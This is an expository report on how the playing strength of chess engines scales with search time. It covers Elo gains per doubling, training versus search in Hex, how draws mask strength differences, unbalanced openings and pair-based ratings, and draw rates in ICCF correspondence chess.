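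The Stockfish developers found a similar trend across their own versions. *Useful data* reports that in very fast games, with five seconds per side plus 0.05 seconds per move, 20% more time added 38 points to version 7 and 25 points to version 15. Since 20% is about a quarter of a doubling, that is roughly 145 and 93 points per doubling, if the gain is proportional over that short range.

A better evaluation function leaves fewer mistakes for a longer search to correct, which would explain why newer versions gain less from a doubling. Faster search has raised the gain. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, one contributor was stunned that a doubling still brought more than 70 points, as it had 20 years earlier, when engines were 1,000 points weaker. Schröder replied that each extra ply used to multiply the work by three or four, but now multiplies it by only one and a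 half to two. A doubling therefore adds about twice as many plies as before, which has made up for the lower value of each ply.

### Search guided by a neural network

Zhang and Sandholm note that DeepMind's 2017 results for AlphaZero follow the same pattern in ordinary chess, with large gains from more search time but somewhat diminishing returns. Braun measured the pattern over a much wider range in September 2026. When the program played the move its network ranked first, without any search, it was rated 1,658. With 100,000 visits per move, which still took less than five seconds, it reached 3,251.

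| Visits per move | Elo rating | Gain over previous row | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

The ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13, not self-play. Stockfish was limited to a fixed number of nodes, and its ratings at those limits came from someone else's earlier calibration. Braun played two 100-game matches at each budget, one against a weaker setting of Stockfish and one against a stronger setting, and used the result closer to 50%. At 1,000 visits, the two matches gave ratings about 100 points apart (2,823 and 2,925). If the table used the other match in each pair, the gain from the last tenfold increase would be 179 points instead of 137. The program ran 16 visits in parallel at the largest budget but one at a time at 1,000. Running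 visits in parallel makes the search less efficient, so the ratings understate the gain from more visits.

Braun also trained a network with about one-thirteenth as many parameters to imitate the full one. Increasing the smaller network's visits from 10,000 to 100,000 raised its rating by 176 points to 2,873, which is about the strength of the full network with 1,000 visits. The smaller network therefore needed about a hundred times as many visits to reach that strength, though each visit took less computation.

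### Trading training for search

More computation can make a program stronger in training as well as in search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) examined both by applying AlphaZero's method to Hex, a game in which players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Draws are impossible, and the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure ratings as a distance from perfect play. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and had each version play 1,024 games against every other.

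At first, extra training made no difference to the best available player. Its rating then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until it reached perfect play. That rise equals 150 points per doubling, enough to score about 70% against an opponent with half the computation. Jones rounds this to two wins in three.

Jones compares that result to a simple game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws 2n numbers against an opponent's n holds the highest of the 3n numbers two times out of three. Each doubling therefore adds 400 × log10(2), or about 120 Elo points, whether n is ten or ten million. Jones suggests that Hex players might have pools of strategies that grow in the same way, but he treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

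*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found a steady gain from training in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They expressed it as a power law of playing strength. Each player has a strength γ, defined so that player A's expected score against player B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). An Elo rating is then 400 × log10 γ plus a constant. If the rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation C, γ is proportional to C raised to a fixed power. For Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, the power is 1.25.

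Jones took trained networks for the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 node to 512. As search increased, each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve that differed from the effect of training, rising little at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Comparing networks at different stages of training showed that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. This held until the search was down to a single node. At this rate, a network with 100 times the training needs about 1/225 of the search to play equally well.

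The measured trade-off between training and search surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise. The developer also trains the program only once, but the user has to run the search at every move. A developer who expects a program to play millions of games therefore has more reason to put compute into training than someone who wants the best possible move in a single position.

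### The shape of the curve

A constant gain per doubling gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Jones's training results have this shape between the two flat parts, and Fruit's come close to it over a factor of 16. The tester of the engine Gaviota reports in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that its gain settled at about 125 points per doubling. But in the same thread, Komodo gained 107 points when its time per move doubled from half a second to one second, and 81 when it doubled from two seconds to four.

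As thinking time increases, strong chess programs more often keep improving by smaller amounts than stop improving, as in the series for Komodo and Braun's program. A plateau is clearest in Hex, because the strongest programs can reach the limit set by perfect play. Chess must have a limit too, but none of the doubling series reached it.

These shapes may be parts of a single curve. A weak engine with little time is on the steep part, and stronger software or more time moves it towards the flat part. The results for the 11 engines mostly fit this idea, but there are exceptions. Koivisto 6.0, for example, was rated about 100 points below Stockfish 11 but gained less from every doubling. An engine's rating at one speed is therefore a poor predictor of its gain from extra time.

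### Why gains in self-play may not carry over

The same improvement in search can bring fewer Elo points against other opponents than in self-play. Two copies of a program share an evaluation function, so they misjudge the same positions in the same way. The copy with more time usually finds what the other finds and a little more, and few other differences affect the result. A different engine may evaluate some positions better and others worse, whatever the thinking time. These differences decide some of the games, leaving fewer for the extra time to decide. For this reason, rebel13.nl calls the ratings it calculated from self-play "imaginary".

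There is some evidence on how much self-play exaggerates the gain from a doubling. Larry Kaufman, one of Komodo's developers, realised that the engine's 64-bit version differed from its 32-bit version only in running almost exactly twice as fast. Both played many different opponents on the CCRL lists, so the difference between their ratings gave the value of a doubling without self-play. It was about 90 points at blitz speed and 70 in games ten times slower. Kai Laskos, a forum member, calculated 98 and 62 points for the same conditions, using a formula he had derived from self-play matches of 2,000 to 4,000 games. Self-play overestimated the gain slightly at the faster speed and underestimated it at the slower one, so it was a fair guide for Komodo, but one engine is not enough to show that this holds generally.

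The measured gain from doubling the thinking time can depend more on the choice of openings than on the choice of opponent. The Stockfish developers matched version 14 against version 17 at several time limits, with more than 70,000 games per match. In half of these matches, version 17 had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. In those matches, doubling version 14's time from four times that amount to eight times gained it 42 rating points from deliberately unbalanced openings but only 12 from ordinary ones, where far more games ended in draws.

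Laskos eventually stopped making general statements about the value of a doubling. In November 2020, in the last pages of *Doubling of time control*, he wrote that the value depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. A few years earlier, he had estimated that Komodo would gain nothing from doublings in self-play once it reached a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800. He also withdrew the idea of a fixed rating for perfect play. A perfect player that didn't try to set problems for its opponents might draw most of its games against weaker engines and end up rated below an imperfect engine that beats them.

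### From seconds to days

The longest searches in the Komodo series averaged 50 seconds per move. Reaching 48 hours per move would take 11.8 more doublings, and the whole series covers only eight. Estimating the gain over that range requires extending the curve with a formula, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which formula is used.

A forum member called Ajedrecista replied to fastgm in October 2016 with a curve that levels off at 863 points above the fastest version. It predicted gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 points for the next four doublings. The ceiling was an assumption, an average of eight estimates from the data. Ajedrecista's first version of the curve, which rose towards a perfect score, missed the last measured total by 195 points. Laskos's formula, which has no ceiling, gives the value of a doubling as 100 × t^(−0.15), where t is the time per move in seconds before the doubling.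 A third rule, that each doubling is worth 14% less than the previous one, also fits the Komodo figures fairly closely. The table compares what the three rules imply.

| Rule | Largest error for one measured doubling | Predicted gain from 50 seconds to 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ajedrecista's curve with a ceiling | 10 points | 80 points |
| Each doubling worth 14% less | 14 points | 260 points |
| Laskos's formula | 18 points | 400 points |

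The curve with a ceiling fits best, but the differences in fit are small compared with the fivefold difference in the predictions. Even a perfect fit at short time budgets wouldn't show which prediction is right at long ones, because conditions change as thinking time grows. Over two days, an engine fills its hash table and has to repeat work, and it may still misjudge the same fortresses it misjudges after a minute.

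Extrapolation works over shorter ranges. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a flexible formula to part of Jones's search curve for one Hex network and accurately predicted the rest. But the curve covers only nine doublings, from 1 node to 512, in a game where the maximum playing strength is known.

An ordinary tester can't directly measure the gain at 48 hours per move because the games would take too long. In the Komodo series, each side made about 92 moves per game. At that length, a match of 3,000 games between one side with 48 hours per move and another with 24 would take a single processor core about 2,260 years. Even 100 games would take 75 years, and their margin of error could easily be larger than the gain.

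## Why draws hide differences in strength at long time budgets

When two chess engines both get more time, the rating gap between them usually shrinks. The weaker engine may now play almost as well as the stronger one. Or it may still make serious mistakes far more often, but both engines make so few that nearly every game ends in a draw. We can't tell which is happening from the ratings alone, because both push the score towards 50%.

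### The arithmetic of draws

Suppose engine A plays engine B in fast games and wins 35%, draws 50% and loses 15%. Its score is 60%, a lead of about 70 Elo points. In slow games, A draws 98%, wins 1.4% and loses 0.6%. It still wins seven games for every three it loses, but its score is now 50.4%, a lead of about 3 points.

A could also score 50.4% by winning 25.4% of the games, drawing 50% and losing 24.6%. In that match the engines really have converged, since B wins almost as often as A. The rating lead is 3 points in both cases, and only the ratio of wins to losses distinguishes them.

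A smaller lead also takes more games to detect. With W, D and s again standing for the share of wins, the share of draws and the score, the variance of one result is v = W + D/4 − s². A's expected margin over 50% equals two standard errors, or 2√(v/n), when

n = 4v / (s − ½)²

In the fast games, v is 0.35 + 0.125 − 0.36 = 0.115, so n is 4 × 0.115 / 0.1² = 46. In the slow games, v is 0.014 + 0.245 − 0.254016 = 0.004984, so n is 4 × 0.004984 / 0.004² = 1,246.

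| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35% | 50% | 15% | 60% | 70 | 46 |
| Slow, same win–loss ratio | 1.4% | 98% | 0.6% | 50.4% | 3 | 1,246 |
| Slow, engines converged | 25.4% | 50% | 24.6% | 50.4% | 3 | 31,246 |

A needs about the same number of decisive games in the first two matches, 23 and 25, but the slow match takes 27 times as many games to produce them, and each game also takes longer. Even with these totals, A would fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. To reach two standard errors four times out of five, a tester needs roughly twice as many games.

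The slow match with 98% draws shows a ceiling effect, in which a test becomes less able to separate systems because nearly all of them reach the best available result. If B can always draw a share q of its games, A can't score more than 1 − q/2. A's Elo lead therefore can't exceed 191 points when q is 50%, 35 points when q is 90%, or 7 points when q is 98%.

In De Billoëz's thread, John Kominek gave this explanation for why the 2023 experiment rated old versions of Stockfish above newer ones. He used Chess324, a set of 324 shuffled starting positions, and found that Stockfish 12 and later versions could always draw a certain share of the games. Versions 10 and 11 could not, so their ratings kept rising with extra search.

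### Why fast games separate engines better

An engine loses a drawn position only if it makes a mistake large enough to give its opponent a winning position. Engines with little time make many such mistakes, and the weaker engine makes more of them, so a few dozen games can show the difference. With more time, both engines avoid most of these mistakes, and smaller inaccuracies don't affect the result.

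This helps explain why Stockfish 17.1 stood 200 points higher on the blitz list than on the rapid list. Kominek wrote that blitz "heightens sensitivity between engines", while slower games compress the differences. The differences stop growing when games get too fast, since engines with almost no time are too weak to punish each other's mistakes. In Kominek's tests, versions of Stockfish from 12 onwards differed most at 2^14 to 2^18 nodes per move, which takes less than a third of a second at a million nodes per second.

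Computer Chess Index (2026) has rated versions of Stockfish at three speeds, each with a small increment per move, using the same balanced openings. From version 11 to version 18, the ratings span 395 points with 8 seconds per game, 244 with one minute and 225 with 2 minutes 24 seconds. The narrower range also makes neighbouring versions hard to rank. At one minute, versions 17.1 and 18 have the same rating, and version 15 is nine points ahead of its successor, 15.1.

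Part of that compression is probably real convergence, because older versions gain more from extra time. The Stockfish developers' matches between versions 14 and 17 help separate this convergence from the effect of draws, because the developers counted which version won each pair of games with colours reversed. The table uses the matches in *Useful data* where both versions had the same time, each with 35,840 pairs.

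| Openings | Time per game | Elo lead of version 17 | Pairs won by 17 | Level pairs | Pairs won by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 108 | 19,151 | 16,073 | 616 |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 72 | 13,475 | 22,234 | 131 |
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 165 | 28,889 | 6,509 | 442 |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 164 | 30,376 | 5,269 | 195 |

With the longer time limit, version 17's Elo lead on balanced openings fell by a third, even though it went from winning 31 pairs for each one it lost to winning 103. On unbalanced openings, where fewer games are drawn, the lead hardly changed. Draws therefore explain most of the apparent narrowing in strength.

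The developers also estimated that version 14 would need about 6 times as much time as version 17 to play level with it at the faster speed, and about 16 times as much at the slower one. The 16-fold figure is an extrapolation, since the largest handicap in those matches was eightfold. The increase from 6 to 16 doesn't prove that the difference in quality grew. Each doubling of time helps less at longer budgets, so version 14 would need more doublings to make up even a constant difference.

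### Starting from unbalanced openings

If White starts with a clear advantage, a smaller mistake by either side is enough to change the result. In August 2021, Pohl announced in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* that Stockfish's testing system was switching to openings that give White such an advantage, which would lower the share of draws from about 90% to about 50%. An engine scored the advantage at 0.90 to 1.19 pawns. Pohl has since published a series of openings graded by White's advantage, with each step up lowering the share of draws by about five percentage points. Testers can use the series to keep draws at Pohl's recommended 45–60% as engines and computers improve.

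The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running tournament on powerful hardware, uses the same method. In the Season 26 final, called the superfinal, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero had to play openings chosen by Jeroen Noomen, once with each colour. They drew 52% of the games, according to *season 26 superfinal statistics* (2024). In a bonus match that season, played at a faster, rapid time limit from the normal starting position, the two engines drew all 100 games, according to Jouni Uski in the forum thread *Chess is a Draw* (2024). The openings affected the draw rate far more than the time limit did.

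Openings reveal differences in strength only if White's advantage falls within a narrow range. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* explained that TCEC aims for positions that White should win about half the time, with a score close to +1.00. Even at +0.80, almost every pair of games would be two draws. If the advantage is too large, White wins both games. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user complained that Stockfish's set had this second problem. A developer replied that the team was monitoring the positions and saw no urgent need to change them.

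A match from unbalanced openings measures how well an engine uses an advantage and defends against one. These skills overlap with the skills needed to play well from the normal starting position, but they aren't identical. Stockfish's developers expected the new openings to favour changes that helped the engine in sharp positions, but they couldn't predict how this would affect its development.

The size of a rating difference also depends on the openings. In *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1* (2023), Larry Kaufman compared the two versions in two matches of 1,000 games at the same blitz speed. Stockfish 16's rating gain was 45 points with Pohl's openings and 11.5 with a standard set. "Elo gains only have meaning now with the details specified," he concluded. He had warned in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some testers on a shared rating list used unbalanced openings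 and others didn't, a top engine's rating would depend on how many games it had played with each kind.

In another example, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) listed Stockfish 18 only 7 points ahead of the rival engine Reckless in games from the Chess324 positions. Stockfish had beaten Reckless that spring in the TCEC Season 29 superfinal (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). The score was 59–41 (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026), which corresponds to a lead of about 63 points. The openings may not explain the whole difference, because hardware, time limits and possibly engine versions also differed, and 100 games leave a wide margin of error.

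### Counting pairs instead of games

The contributor tpr explained in the Lichess thread how to read a pair of games played from the same opening with colours reversed. Two draws suggest the opening is a theoretical draw, and one win for each engine suggests it is winning for one side. If one engine wins a game and draws the other, at least one of them has made a decisive mistake, because the same opening can't be both a win and a draw.

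The two results in a pair aren't independent. An opening that gives White a win in the first game will probably do so in the second, and the two results then cancel out. Michel calls this correlation "quite strong" in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*. Stockfish's testers therefore treat each pair as one result with five possible scores: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points.

A match of 50,000 games between Stockfish 17.1 with and without endgame tablebases shows how much counting by pairs helps. 55% of the games were decisive, but only 43% of the pairs had a winner. Among the level pairs, those with one win each outnumbered those with two draws by 1.37 to 1, a ratio that *From SF wiki* explains. If the games were independent, the margin of error would be about ±2.3 Elo. Counting by pairs reduces it to ±1.5, which is equivalent to playing more than twice as many games.

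Scoring by pairs also raises the limit on the measurable difference. Suppose A is so much stronger than B that it wins every game with White and draws every game with Black. A scores 75% of the points but wins 100% of the pairs. When Stockfish's developers announced version 19, they reported its Elo gain and also that it won more than three times as many pairs as it lost against version 18.

Counting won pairs treats a win plus a draw the same as two wins. It therefore measures how often one engine does better in an opening, and can make a small but consistent advantage look overwhelming.

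### Rating formulas that adjust for draws

The simplest adjustment is to leave draws out. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested treating a draw as unfinished, with the players starting new games until one of them wins. Kaufman replied that such a rating is called WILO, for "wins/losses". Engine A wins seven games for every three it loses in both the fast and the slow games, so it would lead by 147 points in each.

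The tester still needs about 1,250 slow games to establish that A is ahead, because leaving draws out of the formula doesn't produce more decisive games. It can also exaggerate tiny differences. In *ELO rating*, a contributor asked whether 2 wins, no losses and 998 draws would count as one engine beating another. The ordinary formula gives a lead of 0.7 points for that result, while the formula without draws gives an infinite lead.

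A newer formula uses pairs. vondele (2024), in *Add normalized game pair Elo to stats*, proposed adding it to the results that Stockfish's testing system reports. It is

100 × log10((2 × WW + WD) / (2 × LL + LD))

where WW is the number of pairs in which the engine won both games, WD the number with a win and a draw, LL the number with two losses, and LD the number with a loss and a draw. Level pairs don't appear in it. In the matches with 60 seconds per game, the formula puts version 17 ahead of version 14 by 205 points on balanced openings and 221 on unbalanced ones. The ordinary Elo leads were 72 and 164, so the new measure depends much less on the openings. It also shows the lead growing with the longer time limit, from 155 points on balanced openings and 185 on unbalanced ones.

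Naphthalin, the developer who devised the measure, explained that ordinary rating differences no longer add up among the strongest engines. If A beats B by 20 points and B beats C by 20, A may beat C by 60 or more. Unbalanced openings cause the opposite problem when one engine is much stronger, because its score tends to level off near 75%. If A scores 70% against B and B scores 70% against C, A might score only 74% against C, where the Elo formula predicts about 84%.

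The pair formula assumes a model of how engines make mistakes, and it is meant for engines that draw more than about 80% of their games from balanced openings. Among weaker players, 100 ordinary Elo points might correspond to only 50 points from the pair formula. The formula also fails if one side wins no pairs, because the ratio then becomes infinite. Even in a match of 71,680 games, the 205-point figure depends on only 131 pairs that version 14 won.

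Stockfish's testers already used another measure, normalized Elo, which divides an engine's advantage by the random variation in its results. A developer called vdbergh pointed out in the same discussion that it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games needed to show which engine is stronger. A's normalized Elo advantage in the slow games is about a fifth of its advantage in the fast ones, while its ordinary Elo lead falls to a twenty-fifth. Normalized Elo is useful for planning a test, but it depends on the match as much as on the engines, and it still falls as draws increase.

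### Giving some draws a higher score

Another approach is to score some draws as better than others. In the forum thread *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?* (2019), Kaufman proposed counting king and bishop, or king and knight, against a bare king as a win. A player who escaped with endless checks would get 0.3 points and the opponent 0.7. He expected these two changes to have a huge effect but gave no test results. The forum member Ozymandias recalled that organisers of freestyle chess, in which players may use engines, had once tried a 0.7–0.3 split for stalemate (when a player who isn't in check has no legal move), with very little effect.

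DeepMind tested a stronger version of the stalemate rule, which counts stalemate as a win for the attacker, by training AlphaZero on chess and on nine variants with slightly different rules. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had the program play itself in each variant 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports that the rule reduced draws by 2.4% at one second but by only 0.8% at one minute, where draws are a bigger problem.

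Draws became more common with longer thinking in every variant, so a change in the rules may only delay the ceiling effect. Changing the rules also changes what the engines should aim for, so the test would measure strength at a slightly different game. An engine that gives up a pawn to reach a safe draw is playing correctly under today's rules, but it may be making a mistake if that kind of draw is worth only 0.3 points.

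### Do draws show near-perfect play?

There is good evidence that Stockfish and Leela play close to perfect chess from the opening position, though Uski went further and took the 100 draws at TCEC as proof that they play it perfectly. If chess is a draw with best play, White's advantage should disappear as both sides improve. In AlphaZero's games under normal rules, White's score fell from 51.8% at one second per move to 50.8% at one minute. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) describes a statistical model of two million Stockfish games, in which about 98% of positions that the engine scores as level end in a draw.

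Human-engine teams with days per move have also drawn nearly all their recent games at the highest level. When tpr cited a rare loss in a correspondence qualifier as evidence that engines could still improve, another contributor replied that even a weak engine rejects the losing move almost at once, and blamed the human player for overruling the engine. The contributor predicted that Stockfish 17.1 could enter such events with three minutes per move and draw every game, but didn't know anyone willing to test this.

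However, a draw doesn't show that either side played perfectly. One side may have made a decisive mistake that the other failed to exploit. Paired games are a better check, since two perfect players would always finish a pair level, whatever the opening. In TCEC's Season 27 superfinal, Stockfish beat Leela by 35 wins to 18 with 47 draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Stockfish finished 17 points ahead over 50 pairs, and one pair can add at most two points to the lead, so at least nine pairs contained a decisive mistake. In another pair, Stockfish for a while evaluated its position against a fortress as winning. Games in the previous superfinal had averaged roughly 100 seconds per move, so even engines with that much time on powerful hardware are far from perfect in difficult positions.

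That result leaves open whether they play almost perfectly from the normal starting position. One reason for doubt is that both engines may miss the same mistakes. Suppose Black allows a position that White could win with 60 accurate moves, but both engines score it as level. White doesn't look for the win, and the game is drawn even though each side has made a decisive mistake. A person who checks the game with the same engine will probably miss both mistakes too. AlphaZero's games against itself are especially open to this objection. The draws between Stockfish and Leela are stronger evidence because the two programs search and evaluate differently, but according to the Season 27 summary, large disagreements between their scores have become rare. Their agreement could mean that both are right or that both make the same errors.

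The players may also be steering towards safe positions. After White's common first move 1. e4, AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin Defence, a solid line that leads almost by force to equality. Tomašev and colleagues used the probabilities its network gave each move to estimate the variety of its next 20 plies. They found the equivalent of 20 billion equally likely sequences after 1. e4, compared with 6.75 trillion after 1. Nf3. A long run of draws in a few reliable lines shows that those lines are sound, but it is weak evidence of how well the engine would handle other positions. Safe choices don't fully explain AlphaZero's draws, though. Tomašev and colleagues also made it play risky openings such as the King's Gambit, which gave Black a substantial advantage at one second per move. In preliminary tests with more time, most of those games still ended in draws.

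The history of engine chess is another reason for caution, because a draw rate of 99% still left room for much stronger play. Ozymandias reported in 2019 that the top 20 players in a recent freestyle event had drawn more than 99% of their games, and that a low-power laptop was by then enough to avoid losing. Stockfish 10, released in late 2018, is now 272 points behind version 18 on the slowest of the Computer Chess Index lists. The freestyle players had more time and chose their own openings, however, so they might still have drawn against today's engines.

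Nobody has proved that chess is a draw. In May 2024, Blass predicted that nobody would prove even the easier claim, that White can at least draw, within ten years. Another forum member thought that claim followed from White moving first. Blass replied with a symmetrical position in which each side has a king and two advanced pawns, and whoever has to move loses.

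## Correspondence chess from 48 hours to several months per move

Playing thousands of test games at 48 hours per move is impractical, but correspondence players have played at about that pace for decades. Their games are the main evidence about chess at very large time budgets. This evidence is hard to use because the official clock records how long a player has had a position, not how long an engine has searched it.

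### What the rules allow

The ICCF's standard time control gives each player 50 days for every 10 moves, an average of five days per move. Its current rules (2026) let players carry unused time forward, so the limit is 100 days for the first 20 moves and 150 for the first 30. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* lists the same control for the final that began in 2015, and the 32nd final also used it.

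The web server that relays the moves counts each player's time in whole days, rounded down. A reply within 24 hours counts as zero days, and one after five days and 23 hours counts as five. A player can therefore spend almost six days on every move without running out of time.

Very long thinks cost extra. After 20 days on one move, each further day normally counts double, so a player who takes 23 full days loses 26. With B days left on the clock (and B at least 20), the longest possible think in full days is

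20 + (B − 20) / 2

That gives 35 days for the first move when B is 50. Thinking for 90 days would use 160 days of clock time, which a player can have at move 31 at the earliest, and only if the first 30 moves used no more than 40 days. A player who used two days on each of those moves could take 80 days over the next, but would then have to make the following nine within a day each. Anyone who wants more than 40 days for a move must also notify the server in time or forfeit the game.

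Players also get 45 days of leave per calendar year, during which their clocks stop but their computers can keep analysing. A player who takes leave at the end of one year and the start of the next could in principle gain 90 days of analysis that doesn't count against the clock.

Some events use a newer system called triple block, which has no doubling, leave or rounding. Each player starts with 50 days on the clock and 50 or 75 in a bank, and receives a fixed number of extra days after each of the first 50 moves. The ICCF ran one such event from June 2024 to May 2026, with a bank of 50 days and five extra days per move. Each player therefore had 50 + 50 + 5 × 50 = 350 days, half the length of the event. The clock never holds more than 50 days, but players can refill it from the bank in the middle of a move. A player could therefore have spent 100 days on the first move, or 200 on the 21st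 after playing the first 20 immediately.

A rated server game must allow at least 150 days for 50 moves, an average of three days per move. Tournaments for the ICCF's 70th anniversary came close to this minimum. According to KSzGK's *Rules and reminders*, each player had 30 days plus three more per move, which averages six days per move over the first 10 moves but only 3.75 over the first 40. Forty-eight hours per move is very long for an engine test but fast for correspondence chess.

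### From days to doublings

These budgets are much closer together when measured in doublings than in days. Going from three minutes to 48 hours takes 9.9 doublings, while going from 48 hours to the standard average of five days adds only 1.3. Going from 48 hours to 90 days adds 5.5, slightly fewer than the 5.6 doublings an engine gets by going from one hour to 48.

The table gives rough estimates of the gains from the extra time. The depth column assumes that Stockfish 17 keeps adding 3.2 plies per doubling, as it did up to depth 50. The rating columns extrapolate from the three rules fitted to Komodo's games against itself, which used at most 50 seconds per move.

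| Time per move | Doublings beyond 48 hours | Extra depth | Elo gain, curve with a ceiling | Elo gain, each doubling worth 14% less | Elo gain, Laskos's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.3 | 4 plies | about 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 35 days | 4.1 | 13 plies | about 0 | 24 | 58 |
| 90 days | 5.5 | 18 plies | about 0 | 29 | 72 |

The depth figures are probably too high, because memory limits long searches. The larger rating figures are doubtful because they come from an old engine whose games still often ended in a win for one side. If the side with 48 hours can draw 98% of its games, no amount of extra time can put its opponent more than 7 Elo points ahead.

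A 7-point lead corresponds to a score of 51%. Over the 16 games each player plays in a full-sized championship final, that is 8.16 points instead of 8, or one draw turned into a win about every three finals. Thinking for five days, or even 90, instead of 48 hours therefore probably makes very little difference in games from ordinary openings. This estimate assumes that both sides let an engine run for the whole time, which few correspondence players do.

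### Clock time and engine time

Correspondence players have less engine time per move than the official limit allows, mainly because they play many games at once. In the forum thread *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine* (2021), a contributor called Milos calculated the engine time available to a player with one computer. At 10 moves in 50 days, ten simultaneous games require 100 moves, which leaves 12 hours for each. The 16 games of a championship final leave 7.5 hours per move, four doublings less than the official five days.

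Those figures assume that every opponent replies instantly. If opponents also use all their time, the computer has about twice as long per move, because it can keep working while they think. But many players enter several tournaments. Leto, arguing with Milos, had finished 17 games in the previous three months and said that a player without a room full of computers must choose which positions to give the time to.

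Hardware differs about as much as thinking time. Jouni (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, guessed that one finalist, Tansel Turgut, was using a machine with 256 processor threads. Before any loss from parallel search, that is five doublings more than a desktop computer with eight threads, almost as large a difference as between 48 hours and 90 days of thinking time.

Outsiders can't correct for these differences because the server stores the moves and their dates, but not whether an engine ran for ten minutes or for the whole five days.

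A move can also draw on more work than its recorded time shows. Players may consult opening books, endgame tablebases and databases of earlier games, and they can analyse likely positions before they arise. Stephen Ham, an American correspondence grandmaster, stressed in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021) that every finished ICCF game goes into an archive open to other players. A player may therefore reply within minutes by using weeks of analysis from someone else's game.

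### The world championship finals

In a final, everyone plays everyone else once, and all the games run at the same time. The table shows the three most recent finals.

| Final | Dates | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | June 2020 to October 2022 | 136 of 136 | 119 | 17 |
| 33rd | November 2022 to August 2025 | 136 of 136 | 126 | 10 |
| 34th | Since December 2024 (as of August 2026) | about 57 of 105 | all | none |

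One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. The other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games they played among themselves, or 97%. Jon Edwards of the United States won the title on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. Everyone had the same time limit, so the 13 losses don't show how much extra time improves play.

Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died in December 2023 with ten of his games in the 33rd final unfinished, and his opponents in those games received wins. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), these were the only wins of the tournament, and the ten players shared the title. The six who had already drawn with Dronov finished half a point behind. Under a rule in force since January 2026, an adjudicator judges the position in such unfinished games.

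The 34th final started with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 qualified and willing players. By 23 August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The 35th final, originally due in late 2026, is now planned for the second or third quarter of 2027.

Together, the 33rd and 34th finals had produced about 183 completed games without a decisive result on the board. If those games were independent, then with 95% confidence the true share of decisive games would be below about 1.6%. The real figure may be a little higher, because the games still running in the 34th final could include the hardest-fought ones.

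These draws can't be credited to days of thinking, because Stockfish and Leela also drew all 100 games of their rapid match from the normal starting position. Better hardware also had no obvious benefit, if Jouni was right about Turgut's machine. Turgut drew 15 games and won one, and the opponent in that game had died.

Decisive games in other strong events often have causes that a deeper search couldn't have prevented. Ruggeri Laderchi's *Report of the Non-Title Tournaments Commissioner* (2025) says that in the anniversary tournament for former champions and elite players, the organisers excluded one player and another withdrew by resigning all remaining games, which "seriously affected" the final table. In the final of the anniversary Chess960 cup, according to the same report, six losses on time affected the standings, one of them after a serious blunder. That final had only 42 games and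 took until June 2026 to finish, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

Players also make mistakes that an engine would have detected. In *Can current top engines still be beaten?* (2020), OneTrickPony examined an ICCF game that Black had lost by advancing a pawn two squares on move 41. Stockfish detected the problem in about five seconds. At depth 50, it scored the position as exactly level if the pawn advanced one square instead. The player may have entered the wrong move. In the thread that Jouni started, Blass wrote that it would be no surprise if the 33rd final had only one win, because a player miscopied the engine's move.

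### Draw rates at different levels

Draws are much less common among weaker correspondence players. Ozymandias counted draws in a private database covering about three years up to January 2021 and posted the figures in the same thread as Ham.

| Players included | Games | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| All except the very weakest | not given | almost 60% |
| Also leaving out those who check only some positions with a computer | over 140,000 | over 75% |
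| About 2,500 serious players | 65,000 | 90% |
| Almost 1,000 of the strongest | over 14,000 | over 95% |

Each row includes the players in the rows below it, so the table understates the differences between groups. Removing the serious players' 65,000 games from the 140,000 in the row above leaves a draw rate of only about 62%. Ozymandias defined the groups, which don't correspond to published rating bands. By November 2025, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel put the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments.

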